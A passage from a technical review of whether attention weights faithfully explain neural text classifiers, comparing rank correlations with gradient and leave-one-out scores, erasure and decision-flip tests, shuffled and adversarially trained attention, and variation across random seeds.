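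The correlation averaged 0.80 for additive attention across encoders and datasets, but only 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention. It was highest, at 0.92, for a BiLSTM with additive attention, the combination in Jain and Wallace's main results. When Wen and colleagues froze a trained model's hidden states and trained a new attention layer on them, the correlation was as high as before. It fell on every dataset, though by very different amounts, when they fixed the attention weights and trained the rest of the model. This suggests that the attention layer learns to find informative hidden states.

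The 0.92 is compatible with Jain and Wallace's 0.37 for IMDB. It concerns hidden states, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the link from hidden states to input words remains to be studied. It is also a correlation over ranks pooled across many texts, so top-ranked hidden states can be the most informative on average even if the top-ranked one in a particular review is not. Finally, a hidden state can contain information about the output without affecting it much. In a BiLSTM, many positions may contain much the same information about a review's sentiment.

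One check by Wen and colleagues suggests that the measure is rather permissive. They trained models to make nearly the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights, and the correlation fell by at most 0.09. They see this as a sign of robustness, but on AG News the two sets of weights had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.66, close to the maximum. Two almost entirely different heatmaps of the same article can therefore both score well on this measure.

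Models with lower correlations also tended to have more uniform weights. The order of nearly equal weights was not a reliable guide even to the hidden states, so a reader can't infer much from small differences in shading.

### Words that hardly matter

Most words in a review matter little, but their ranking can largely determine tau. If attention and gradients put the same five words at the top of an average IMDB review, in the same order, but rank the other 174 words independently of each other, the expected tau is only 0.06. For a 19-word sentence with three important words, it is 0.30. A low tau can therefore occur even when the two methods agree perfectly about the words a reader would notice, and a higher tau doesn't show that they agree about those words.

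Jain and Wallace accept that noise from irrelevant words may lower their figures, but they give two reasons for thinking it is not the whole explanation. First, noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet that correlation was higher than BiLSTM attention's correlation with either score, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. Second, attention agreed much better with both kinds of scores in the average encoder than in the BiLSTM, with a difference of about 0.375 for leave-one-out scores.

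Neither reason is conclusive. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a word, so they can agree about small effects as well as large ones. In the average encoder, α_t is a factor in both scores, which helps to put even the unimportant words in the same order. BiLSTM attention may still identify the top few words and fail only on the rest. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this and add that it would be hard to choose how many words to compare. Snell and colleagues' top-5% comparison is this kind of check, but for hidden states.

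People who use explanations care mostly about the highest-ranked features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, who typically looked at the top five to ten features. Krishna and colleagues therefore proposed measures such as the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. They compared six established methods on several types of model, including LSTMs, and found that the methods often disagreed by these measures too.

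### Disagreement among the established methods

A low correlation counts against attention only if the scores on the other side deserve more trust. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, checked whether well-known importance methods agree with each other. Besides LIME, they used four:

- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.
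- DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on these two methods to approximate Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added.

They trained BiLSTMs of Jain and Wallace's design and DistilBERT models, and applied every method to 500 test texts from each of five datasets. SST and IMDB have single texts. SNLI, MultiNLI (a similar dataset) and Quora (duplicate questions) have pairs. These are some of the mean tau values for the BiLSTMs:

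| Dataset | Attention with each of the five methods | LIME with Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SST | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| MultiNLI | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| SNLI | 0.22 to 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Quora | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

For DistilBERT, the established methods had a mean tau of 0.11 with each other, excluding comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version. Their agreement with attention rollout was slightly higher, at 0.17. Neely and colleagues argue that judging methods by agreement would imply that at most one of them is close to the right ranking. They reject the assumption that there is a single right ranking. For example, if two words together make a contradiction, nothing determines which should rank higher.

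The argument is strong for DistilBERT and for sentence pairs, but weaker for the models Jain and Wallace mainly studied. On single texts with a BiLSTM, the established methods agree fairly well with each other but less well with attention, which supports Jain and Wallace's result. On SNLI, their one exception, attention agrees better with DeepLIFT (0.32) than Integrated Gradients or LIME does.

Attention's correlations may also be low because the attention layer contributes little to some models. When Neely and colleagues replaced the learned weights in their BiLSTMs with uniform ones, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the same on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace's correlations are lowest, and on AG News. They consider such datasets poor tests of attention as an explanation, although they found the correlation experiments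 convincing. Attention did help in their Diabetes models, raising the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) from 0.71 to 0.78, but Jain and Wallace's correlations on that dataset are still only 0.38 to 0.47.

Established methods can also agree because they have similar designs. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP had a tau of 0.97 on SST, which is unsurprising since one builds on the other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to hidden choices, such as how a method defines an absent feature and which baseline it uses. Leave-one-out deletes the word, for example, while LIME replaces it with a placeholder. Both results can be correct answers to different questions, and Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is right is usually ill-posed.

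Newer studies still find disagreement. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 20 tokens from five methods, one of which multiplies attention by gradients. The methods agreed more on medical categories that the model classified well than on ambiguous ones. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored a model's internal features instead of words. Two gradient methods agreed strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP, but the weights of a classifier trained on those features agreed with none of the three. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) mentions that raw attention in transformers correlated weakly and inconsistently with Shapley interaction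 values in a few sample sentences.

### Agreement and faithfulness

Without a known correct ranking, a correlation shows only whether two methods order the words similarly. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that it is subjective how high the correlation should be for attention to count as a reliable explanation. The correlation also depends on which score attention is compared with. For BiLSTMs on SST, the mean tau between attention and a gradient-based score is about 0.4 in Jain and Wallace's experiments, 0.25 in Meister and colleagues', and 0.11 to 0.14 in Neely and colleagues'.

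If a reader takes darker shading in a heatmap to mean that deleting the word would change the output more, leave-one-out scores test that claim directly, and a low correlation with attention weights can refute it. For BiLSTMs, the claim is often wrong about which of two words matters more, though tau doesn't measure how often it is wrong about the top few words. Attention may still explain something else, such as which hidden states the model combined.

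A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), shows heatmaps from different methods that mostly highlight the same word, "technically", although their mean tau is 0.01. It recommends having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task, alongside diagnostic tests. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the human check would assess plausibility, not faithfulness.

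High agreement would not establish faithfulness either. Two methods can be wrong in the same way, and these comparisons ignore whether a word counts for or against the predicted label. In the earlier four-word review, "plot thin acting superb", attention ranks "thin" first and "superb" second. If the encoder doesn't mix words, the leave-one-out scores rank "superb" first by a tiny margin, followed by "thin", "acting" and "plot". Tau is 0.5, higher than any of the BiLSTM averages in Jain and Wallace's experiments, even though "thin", the darkest word in the heatmap, counted against the predicted label.

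## What happens when highly weighted items are removed

A rank correlation compares attention with a second score that may be no better at measuring importance. A more direct test is to change the weights and see how the prediction changes. Serrano and Smith did this in 2019, independently of Jain and Wallace, with text classifiers they had already trained.

Serrano and Smith also asked a narrower question than Jain and Wallace, who compared attention with scores for the input words. In that comparison, an encoder that mixes information from different words could make attention look like a poor explanation. Serrano and Smith ignored everything before the attention layer and asked only whether the weights rank that layer's inputs, the hidden states, by their importance to the output. They consider this the least one could expect of attention.

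### Erasing at the attention layer

To erase an item, they set its weight to zero and rescale the others, as in the four-word example, then run the output layer on the new weighted average. They don't rerun the encoder, so the remaining hidden states don't change. The rescaled weights are the same as if the softmax had skipped that position.

Without rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero as items are removed. Such vectors never occurred in training, so the model's output for them might not reflect how it processes ordinary texts.

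Rescaling also passes the erased item's weight to the others, as with "plot" in the four-word review. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports an extreme case in a transformer. Some positions gave 99% of their attention to a token whose value vector was close to zero, so the token itself added almost nothing. Removing it and rescaling the other weights still changed the output at those positions about six times as much as at positions that hardly attended to the token.

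The earlier erasure formula, α_t (z − s_t) / (1 − α_t), has a simpler equivalent. If z_rest is the logit after the erasure, the change is

z_rest − z = α_t (z_rest − s_t)

Removing an item changes the classifier's logit by the item's attention weight times the difference between the score of the remaining text and the score of the item. With several classes, this formula holds for each class's logit.

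Serrano and Smith measure the effect of an erasure by the JSD between the class probabilities before and after it, and by whether the predicted class changes, which they call a decision flip.

### The 24 classifiers

The texts come from four datasets with more classes than Jain and Wallace's. Yahoo Answers has ten topics, IMDB has film ratings from 1 to 10, and Amazon and Yelp have five review ratings each. Average text length ranges from 73 words on Amazon to 395 on IMDB.

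Half of the models are hierarchical networks based on the two-layer design by Yang and colleagues. Serrano and Smith test only the last attention layer, so in these models they erase whole sentences. The other half are flat networks with a single attention layer over all the words.

Both kinds of network come in three versions. One has a bidirectional GRU encoder, which can carry information across the whole sequence. Another has a convolutional encoder, which combines each vector with at most two neighbours on either side. The third has no encoder, so a flat network without one computes its weighted average directly from word embeddings.

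Accuracy ranged from 45% on IMDB to 76% on Yahoo Answers. The test doesn't require correct predictions, since an explanation of a wrong prediction can be faithful too.

### Erasing a single item

For each text, Serrano and Smith erased the item with the highest weight, separately erased another item chosen at random, and compared how much each erasure changed the model's output distribution, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). The highest-weighted item had the larger effect in the vast majority of texts. In most of the exceptions, the two items had nearly equal weights.

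This is the paper's most favourable result for attention, but the test is easy to pass because a random word in a flat network usually has a tiny weight, and α_t is a factor in the effect of erasing it. But even when the top weight exceeded the other by 0.4, the two effects were often almost the same, and they differed clearly only when one item dominated the text. However, JSD makes moderate changes look small. If the probability of one of two classes falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the JSD is only 0.01.

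Decision flips are easier to interpret. The table gives the percentage of test texts with each outcome for the hierarchical networks with a recurrent encoder.

| Dataset | Average sentences | Only erasing the top sentence flips | Only erasing the random sentence flips | Both flip | Neither flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
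| Amazon | 4.3 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

If attention ranked sentences well, removing a random sentence would almost never flip a decision that survived removing the top-weighted one. On Amazon, this happened in about a quarter of the texts where exactly one of the two removals caused a flip. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), early studies found that removing low-attention tokens "sometimes caused catastrophic failures". The effect was less dramatic in these single-item tests. In each of the 24 models, at most 6% of texts had a decision that flipped when the random item was removed but not when the top item was.

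Serrano and Smith found it more striking that erasing the most highly weighted sentence left the decision unchanged in 86% to 91% of texts, although most texts have only a few sentences. Erasing the most highly weighted item changed a minority of decisions in every model, from 4.5% to 41%.

They think part of the reason is redundancy. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it. In the formula above, z_rest is then close to s_t, so erasing the item changes little, whatever its weight. These models may also depend little on attention. When Yang and colleagues replaced attention with plain averaging in their hierarchical network, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points on their six datasets.

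### Erasing items until the decision flips

If the evidence is spread over several items, a test should erase several. Erasing a small set of items from the top of a good ranking should change the model's decision. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, had already deleted words from texts in order of importance and counted how many deletions it took to change the label. Serrano and Smith do the same at the attention layer and record the fraction of items erased before the decision first changes.

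They compare four orders:

- descending attention weight
- descending gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight
- descending product of gradient and attention weight
- random order

For predicted class c, with p_k as the probability of class k, the gradient is

∂p_c / ∂α_t = p_c (s_tc − Σ_k p_k s_tk)

The gradient is large for items that favour the predicted class over the others and negative for items that count against it, so those items are erased last. Ranking by attention can't separate the two kinds of item. In the earlier four-word review, erasing just "superb", the first word in gradient order, flips the label, but erasing "thin" and then "superb", as attention order requires, leaves it unchanged.

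Removing items in order of attention weight often flipped the model's decision sooner than removing them in random order, but in models with an encoder it was clearly worse than removing them in order of gradient. In each of these 16 models, the texts where gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of the models, gradient order needed fewer removals than attention order in more than half of all texts. Ordering items by the product of gradient and attention weight was often slightly better still.

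The orders differ among the largest weights as well as the many small ones. In most models, attention order often erased at least about 0.25 more of the original attention weight than the gradient and product orders did before the decision flipped. Some of this difference is unavoidable because attention order removes the heaviest items first.

### The smallest set that flips a decision

Serrano and Smith don't treat gradients as the correct ranking. They wanted to compare attention with the smallest set of items whose erasure flips the decision, but they thought the search would take too much computation because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text. If another ranking flips the decision with fewer erasures, we know that erasing by attention removed more items than necessary, but we can't tell how far either ranking is from the smallest set.

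For a classifier with a linear output layer, though, sorting is enough to find the smallest set. After some erasures, class c still beats class k as long as

Σ α_t (s_tc − s_tk) > 0, summed over the remaining items

Any constant terms in the output layer can be included in the scores. Rescaling divides the sum by a positive number, so it doesn't change the sign. Erasing items in descending order of α_t (s_tc − s_tk) therefore makes k overtake c with the fewest erasures. Repeating this for every rival class and keeping the shortest list gives the smallest set.

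With two classes and no constant terms, this is exactly the product order. Nguyen makes a similar point about plain linear classifiers, for which the best order is to delete words by their contribution. With five or ten classes, the product order compares the predicted class with a mixture of the other classes, so it can fail to find the smallest set. Its advantage over attention is still expected, because it uses almost the same quantity that determines the test result. The gap between the attention order and the best order must be at least as large as the gap between the attention order and the product order.

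### Flips that come late

Whatever the order of removal, many decisions flipped only after a large share of the items had been removed. This is less surprising for the hierarchical networks, which have few sentences to remove, than for the flat networks, which usually have hundreds of words, most with tiny weights. For several combinations of model and order, the median share removed before a decision flipped was still 1 or very close to it.

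A share of 1 means that the decision changed only when the last item was removed. Serrano and Smith remove that item by replacing it with a vector of zeros, and they leave out texts whose label doesn't change even then. In a text with a share of 1, the last item was therefore enough on its own to produce the original label. When items are removed from highest to lowest attention weight, this is the item with the lowest weight.

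They conclude that highly weighted items are often not the reason for the decision. They also doubt that hundreds of words could serve as an explanation, even if all of them were necessary, because a person can't take in that many at once. The two objections are separate, since a long list of words may be a faithful account of a model that spreads its evidence widely. In such a model, the decision will change only after many words are removed, whatever the order of removal. The case against attention as a ranking therefore rests on the other orders changing decisions after fewer removals, not on the late changes alone.

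### Recurrent, convolutional and absent encoders

Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few informative words over many hidden states, and their comparison of encoders supports this. Flat networks with a convolutional encoder changed their predictions after far fewer erasures than those with a recurrent one, and networks without an encoder needed fewer still. In the flat Amazon model without an encoder, at most 12.4% of texts needed more than half their words erased under any of the four erasure orders. The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was smaller in the hierarchical networks, probably because a convolution that includes two neighbouring sentences on either side already covers much of a short text.

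The single-item tests show the same pattern. The next table gives the percentage of texts in which erasing the first item in each order changed the decision. The percentages are averages over the four datasets, calculated from Serrano and Smith's tables for all 24 models.

| Network | Encoder | Attention | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Recurrent | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Flat | Convolutional | 11 | 15 | 26 |
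| Flat | None | 19 | 11 | 32 |
| Hierarchical | Recurrent | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Hierarchical | Convolutional | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| Hierarchical | None | 32 | 37 | 43 |

In a flat network with a recurrent encoder, removing the top-ranked word seldom changes the predicted label, even when words are ranked by the product order. With no encoder, removing that word changes the label in about a third of texts.

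In 10 of the 24 models, removing the item with the largest gradient flipped fewer decisions than removing the item with the largest attention weight. (Serrano and Smith write 14, but their tables give 10.) Ranking by gradient ignores the attention weight, so the first item removed can be one that strongly favours the predicted class but has almost no weight. In those models, the gradient ranking's advantage over the attention ranking must come from texts where both need several removals to flip the decision.

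In models without an encoder, removing items in order of attention weight flips the decision with about as few removals as removing them in order of gradient, or fewer. Ranking items by the product of attention and gradient still often takes fewer removals than ranking by attention alone. Much of attention's poor performance in models with an encoder therefore seems to come from the encoder mixing information between items. The models without an encoder have more readable weights, but they were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones.

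Differences in model confidence may also help explain the earlier flips. In a simple neural network for film reviews, Nguyen found that the label took more deletions to change when the model was more confident. For the orders based on importance scores, the rank correlation between confidence and the share of words deleted was 0.81 to 0.93. Recurrent models may flip later partly because they are more confident. Serrano and Smith noticed that removing items in random order also mostly flipped decisions sooner without an encoder, which they took as a sign that those decisions were more fragile. Differences in confidence are a problem when comparing the same order across encoders, but not when comparing two orders within one model.

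A later experiment suggests that mixing is not the whole explanation. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, used the attention, gradient and product orders on five of Jain and Wallace's datasets, but deleted the words from the text. These are the average fractions of words they had to delete before the label changed, for four of their encoders:

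| Encoder | Attention | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| One word at a time | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The encoder in the last row doesn't mix words, so deleting a word is equivalent to erasing it at the attention layer. All the orders need fewer deletions with this encoder than with the recurrent ones, as in the earlier study, but attention order still needs about twice as many as gradient order. One likely reason is that words opposing the label can also have large weights, as Sun and Lu's analysis predicts, and deleting such a word strengthens the label.

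### Influence on other classes and other tasks

The test uses decision flips, which measure support for the predicted class. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that someone might instead expect the highest weights to mark the items that push the output most strongly towards any class. Their JSD test fits this looser expectation because it counts changes in every direction, and attention does better on it. But they apply it only to single items and don't report how well ranking by attention finds groups of items that are influential in this sense. The stricter decision-flip test is a fair one for readers who take the darkest words in a heatmap as the reasons for the label.

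*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts a more basic objection from Grimsley and colleagues. They argue that a causal explanation requires changing one thing while everything else stays fixed, and that deep networks don't allow this for attention. Erasure in these classifiers comes fairly close to this, since the hidden states stay fixed and the other weights all grow by the same factor. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the same effect can fit different accounts of what a component does. If erasing the hidden state at "waste" flips a decision, the cause may be the word itself or information the encoder added from elsewhere in the review.

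The results may also be specific to tasks with one input text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) repeated the single-item JSD test on several kinds of task in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. For single texts, the difference between removing the top item and removing a random one was again small, even when their weights were far apart. The difference was substantial for pairs of texts and for translation.

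They explain this by arguing that attention over a single text is only a gate, which scales each hidden state using only that text, and so doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. That conclusion is hasty, since a gate also determines what reaches the output. A simpler explanation is the design of their models for text pairs. The classifier receives a weighted average of the first text's hidden states, and the second text can affect that average only through the weights. With uniform weights, the model can't use the second text, and its accuracy on SNLI falls from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. On IMDB, the same change lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

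## Whether very different weights can give the same prediction

Erasure tests a heatmap by taking weight away from some items. Another test keeps every item and moves the weight between them. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that if a classifier would have produced the same output with its weight on other words, the observed weights can't be the reason for that output. The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter is mainly about this argument.

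For the film review where "waste" has the highest weight, Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlight "was" instead and give the same output of 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the label, so a heatmap that highlights either one is misleading.

### Shuffled weights

Their simpler test shuffles the weights. For each text, they keep the hidden states fixed, randomly reorder the weights 100 times, and record the total variation distance (TVD) between each new output and the original. The result for each text is the median distance, which is 0.006 for the film review.

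Across the datasets, the median change in the prediction was small for many texts in which one word had a very large weight. A reader who saw a heatmap of those weights would think the model relied on that word, but moving its weight elsewhere usually made little difference to the prediction.

The decomposition of the logit into α_t s_t shows what this test measures. Over all possible shuffles, every position gets each weight equally often, so its average weight is 1/T. The average logit is therefore the plain mean of the scores, s̄, which is also the logit that uniform weights would give. The variance of the logit around that mean is

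Σ_t (α_t − 1/T)² · Σ_t (s_t − s̄)² / (T − 1)

Shuffling the attention weights produces a large TVD only if both the weights and the scores are uneven. In the four-word review "plot thin acting superb", the scores run from −2 to 4. The 12 distinct arrangements of its weights have a median TVD of 0.16, and three of them change the label. If a text has one dominant weight and shuffling still does little, the hidden states must have similar scores, or the logit must be so extreme that moderate changes barely affect the probability. Either way, weighting some positions more than others was hardly necessary for that prediction.

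### Weights chosen to be as different as possible

In the other test, Jain and Wallace search for several sets of weights for each text that are as far as possible from the original, and from each other, in Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). The output may change by at most 0.01 in TVD for text classification, or 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers. An optimiser adjusts the weights directly, with a heavy penalty for exceeding the limit. The result for each text is the largest JSD from the original among the sets that stay within the limit.

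For many texts, this figure was close to its maximum of 0.69, so the search had moved nearly all the weight to other words. Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for this to be harder when a single word had a large weight.

The limit of 0.01 still allows large changes in the logit when a prediction is confident. If the original output is 0.01, the new one can be anything from 0 to 0.02, so any logit below about −3.9 is allowed. A search could therefore put all the weight on any single hidden state whose score is that low. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "was" can have such a score because it carries information from the rest of the review, possibly including "waste". The two heatmaps may then highlight different words even though the model uses the same evidence.

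The Diabetes dataset was the exception. For hospital summaries that the model labelled positive, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the original. Jain and Wallace again attribute this to the few words that almost determine the positive label, since the prediction drops when those words get too little weight. Results for summaries labelled negative were like those for the other datasets, which is unsurprising because a negative label depends on the absence of such words, and no position in the text represents that absence.

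### Weights as the product of a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter raise two objections. The first is that a trained model's attention weights are constrained, because the model computes them with parameters it learned together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace bypass these parameters and pick new weights separately for each text, so they never show that any single model would produce them. They accept that the weights they found might be unlikely under the attention layer's parameters.

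The other objection, from Wiegreffe and Pinter, is that attention offers *an* explanation and need not offer the only one, so finding another doesn't make the first false. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this too. If several passages in a review would each justify the label, they would want a model to highlight all of them, but they acknowledge that others may accept a sufficient but incomplete explanation, such as a heatmap that shows just one.

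Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests to run on a given model and dataset, rather than offer a general verdict. They apply the tests to BiLSTMs with Jain and Wallace's settings.

### Uniform weights

The simplest test is whether the task needs attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter train a second model with its attention weights fixed at 1/T for a text of T tokens, and compare F1 scores. F1 falls from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. The losses are smaller on SST (0.831 to 0.822), 20 Newsgroups (0.942 to 0.934) and AG News (0.964 to 0.960). They therefore drop the two news datasets but keep SST as a borderline case.

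This test shows whether *some* model can perform well without learned weights, not whether a given trained model relies on its weights. Vashishth and colleagues measured both. They trained and tested models with uniform weights. They also trained models normally, then either made the weights uniform or shuffled them at test time. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for models with additive attention.

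| Dataset | Normal accuracy (%) | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |

On IMDB and Yelp, a model trained without attention learns to compensate, but one trained with attention comes to depend on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's rule therefore excludes datasets too readily. A heatmap is supposed to explain the model that made the prediction, and that model may use attention even when a different model could do without it. On AG News, though, both comparisons show that the weights hardly matter.

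### Gates and pairs of texts

The tasks in the last two rows of the table each take two texts as input, a pair of sentences in MultiNLI and a news article with a question in the CNN data. Vashishth and colleagues use the contrast between these tasks and single-text ones to reconcile the favourable and unfavourable findings about attention. They argue that the weights are meaningful for pairs of texts but only act as a gate for single texts.

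The large losses for text pairs are expected, because the second text can affect the output only through the weights. The idea of a gate does not explain why single-text models differ so much. Their loss from shuffling ranges from 0.9 points on AG News to 7.8 on Yelp.

Their experiment with human annotators measured the relevance of the top-weighted words separately from their effect on the output. The annotators saw 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, in mixed order, and judged whether the three top-weighted words were relevant to the prediction. On IMDB, they judged the words relevant in 84% of the examples with original weights and 12% of those with shuffled weights. Yet the model was still right in 84% of the shuffled examples, compared with 91% of the originals. So the weights on a single text can highlight sensible words even when the model would usually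 make the same prediction with the weights shuffled. On a question-answering task from bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, however, the share of correct answers fell from 98% with the original weights to 24% with shuffled ones.

When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled BERT's attention weights in more and more layers, its accuracy fell substantially for single texts as well, unlike that of the single-text BiLSTMs. Shuffling weights in many layers disrupts much more of the model's computation than shuffling them in a classifier that applies attention only once, near the end.

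### Different random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter also ask how different two sets of attention weights have to be before the difference is remarkable. Training starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data can end with different attention weights even if nobody tries to make them differ. To measure this variation, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random seeds and calculated the JSD between their attention weights and those of the original model.

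On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable across seeds, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there are unusual. On Diabetes, the weights for negative summaries already varied widely from seed to seed, so Wiegreffe and Pinter consider Jain and Wallace's results for that class less impressive.

The seed results can also count against attention as an explanation. In a talk about their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention might be a poor explanation if trained models can have different weights but give similar predictions. The negative Diabetes summaries seem to be such a case. Variation between seeds makes the artificial alternatives less surprising, but it also gives a practitioner less reason to trust the heatmap from any one training run.

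Other explanation methods have a similar problem. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained convolutional and BiLSTM classifiers with ten seeds each on most of Jain and Wallace's datasets. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. They saw similar patterns for attention, gradients and LIME. In one example, two convolutional models gave a text the same correct label with high confidence while attending to completely different words.

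Transformers vary in this way too. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models per dataset, kept those with equivalent accuracy, and explained their predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back from the output to the tokens. In one artificial task, the models had to tell ten-word sentences containing "John" from otherwise identical ones containing "James". The explanations were almost the same for every seed. When "James" was replaced with a random word, so that only the presence or absence of "John" mattered, explanations for the sentences without "John" were clearly less stable, with a correlation of around 0.7 with the average explanation. The negative Diabetes class has the same structure, which probably accounts for some of its variation.

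These findings could mean either that the explanations are unreliable or that the models really do work differently. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, warn against ignoring the second possibility. They discuss tests that alter a text slightly and treat any change in the explanation as a fault if the label stays the same. But an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because with two classes even random reasoning would give the same label half the time. The same caution applies when two models agree on a text.

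### One model trained to attend elsewhere

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter train an adversary, a complete model that has to imitate the original's predictions while using different weights. A single set of parameters must do this for every text. For each training text, the adversary a and the original model b enter the loss

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where ŷ is a model's output and λ sets how much a difference in weights is worth relative to a difference in predictions. With λ = 0 the adversary only imitates. As λ grows, it gives up more accuracy of imitation for more distant weights.

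The table gives F1 on the test set, with the mean JSD from the original weights in brackets. The middle column shows the best model Wiegreffe and Pinter found with a JSD above 0.4, and the last column shows a stronger setting they used for all four datasets.

| Dataset | Original model | Best adversary with JSD above 0.4 | Adversary with λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 (0.409) | 0.690 (0.646) |
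| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 (0.481) | 0.938 (0.576) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 (0.514) | 0.815 (0.623) |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 (0.405) | 0.905 (0.615) |

A trained model can have quite different attention weights and predict just as well. On IMDB, an adversary whose attention weights differ from the original model's by a JSD of 0.405 makes predictions that differ by a mean TVD of only 0.014. Wiegreffe and Pinter choose the models in their main results by F1, but their full results are stronger evidence against attention as an explanation. At a JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, the IMDB adversary has almost the same F1 as the original.

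Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that their trained adversaries' weights diverge less than those found by Jain and Wallace's separate searches for the same change in output, so those searches considerably exaggerate how easily the weights can change. In "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method puts all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gives several words weights above 0.1. On the Diabetes dataset, it is harder to change the weights and keep the predictions. With λ = 0.001, F1 falls below the 0.706 of the model with uniform weights, and the positive class is again the hardest to imitate with different attention. On SST, by contrast, the JSD can rise almost as far as one likes with little change in the output.

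Jain and Wallace's search leaves the hidden states alone but changes the weights independently of the model's parameters. The trained adversary computes its weights from its parameters, but its hidden states differ from the original model's. Neither comparison proves that the original model's weights are a wrong explanation of its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an objection based on the adversary assumes that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. If the adversary has learned to process the text differently, its heatmap should be different.

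### Weights passed to a word-by-word network

The remaining test is whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter replace the BiLSTM with a network that processes each word on its own, much like Jain and Wallace's average encoder. They fix its attention weights in advance for each text and train the rest of the network. The last row uses weights from the adversaries with λ = 0.001. The numbers are F1 scores.

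| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

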